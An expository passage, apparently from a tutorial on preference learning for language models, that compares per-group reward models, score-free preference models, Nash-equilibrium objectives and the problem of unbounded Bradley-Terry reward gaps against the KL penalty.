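If the dataset records who voted, a developer can train a separate reward for each group of raters to see where groups disagree and test invariance directly. Each group's reward has its own arbitrary constant for each prompt. Choosing the response with the highest minimum reward across groups is meant to protect the least satisfied group, but the choice depends on these constants, as it does when taking the minimum of an ensemble. Averaging the rewards removes the constants from comparisons within a prompt, but gives more influence to groups with more consistent raters because the gaps between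 their rewards are larger.

### Preferences without a score

A *preference model* takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that raters prefer the first. It assigns no score to either response, so it can represent cycles and other preferences that break the cycle condition. Sun and colleagues credit Rémi Munos and colleagues with pointing out in 2023 that Bradley-Terry rewards cannot capture such preferences, and that the policy with the highest score may differ from the one that raters prefer.

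Munos and colleagues proposed looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, as Nash averaging does for leaderboards. Two policies each answer the prompt, and each is optimized to win the comparison. At the equilibrium, no other policy's responses win more than half the time on average against the equilibrium policy's. For the three responses in the table above, the equilibrium policy always gives A, which wins 55% of comparisons against both B and C, whereas the Borda count ranks B first. Removing C would not change the equilibrium.

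When preferences form a true cycle, the result can still depend on which responses are available, as with Nash averaging. This approach also ignores how strongly raters feel. In the grant example, the equilibrium policy would never mention the grant, because 80% of students prefer the answer without it.

In 2023, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified another weakness of Bradley-Terry rewards. If A beats B in every sampled comparison, the fitted gap between their rewards grows without limit. A large enough gap outweighs any KL penalty in the formula for the best policy, so the policy may stop producing B after only a handful of comparisons. The researchers proposed maximising the probability of winning instead of its logit. That probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty keeps its effect.

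Choosing the best of eight responses takes eight evaluations if each response gets a score, but 28 if every pair must be compared. A preference model trained only to compare responses to the same prompt also offers no basis for filtering a dataset or setting a threshold across prompts. A developer could calculate each response's average chance of beating a fixed set of other responses to the same prompt, but that average would still depend on which responses were in the set.
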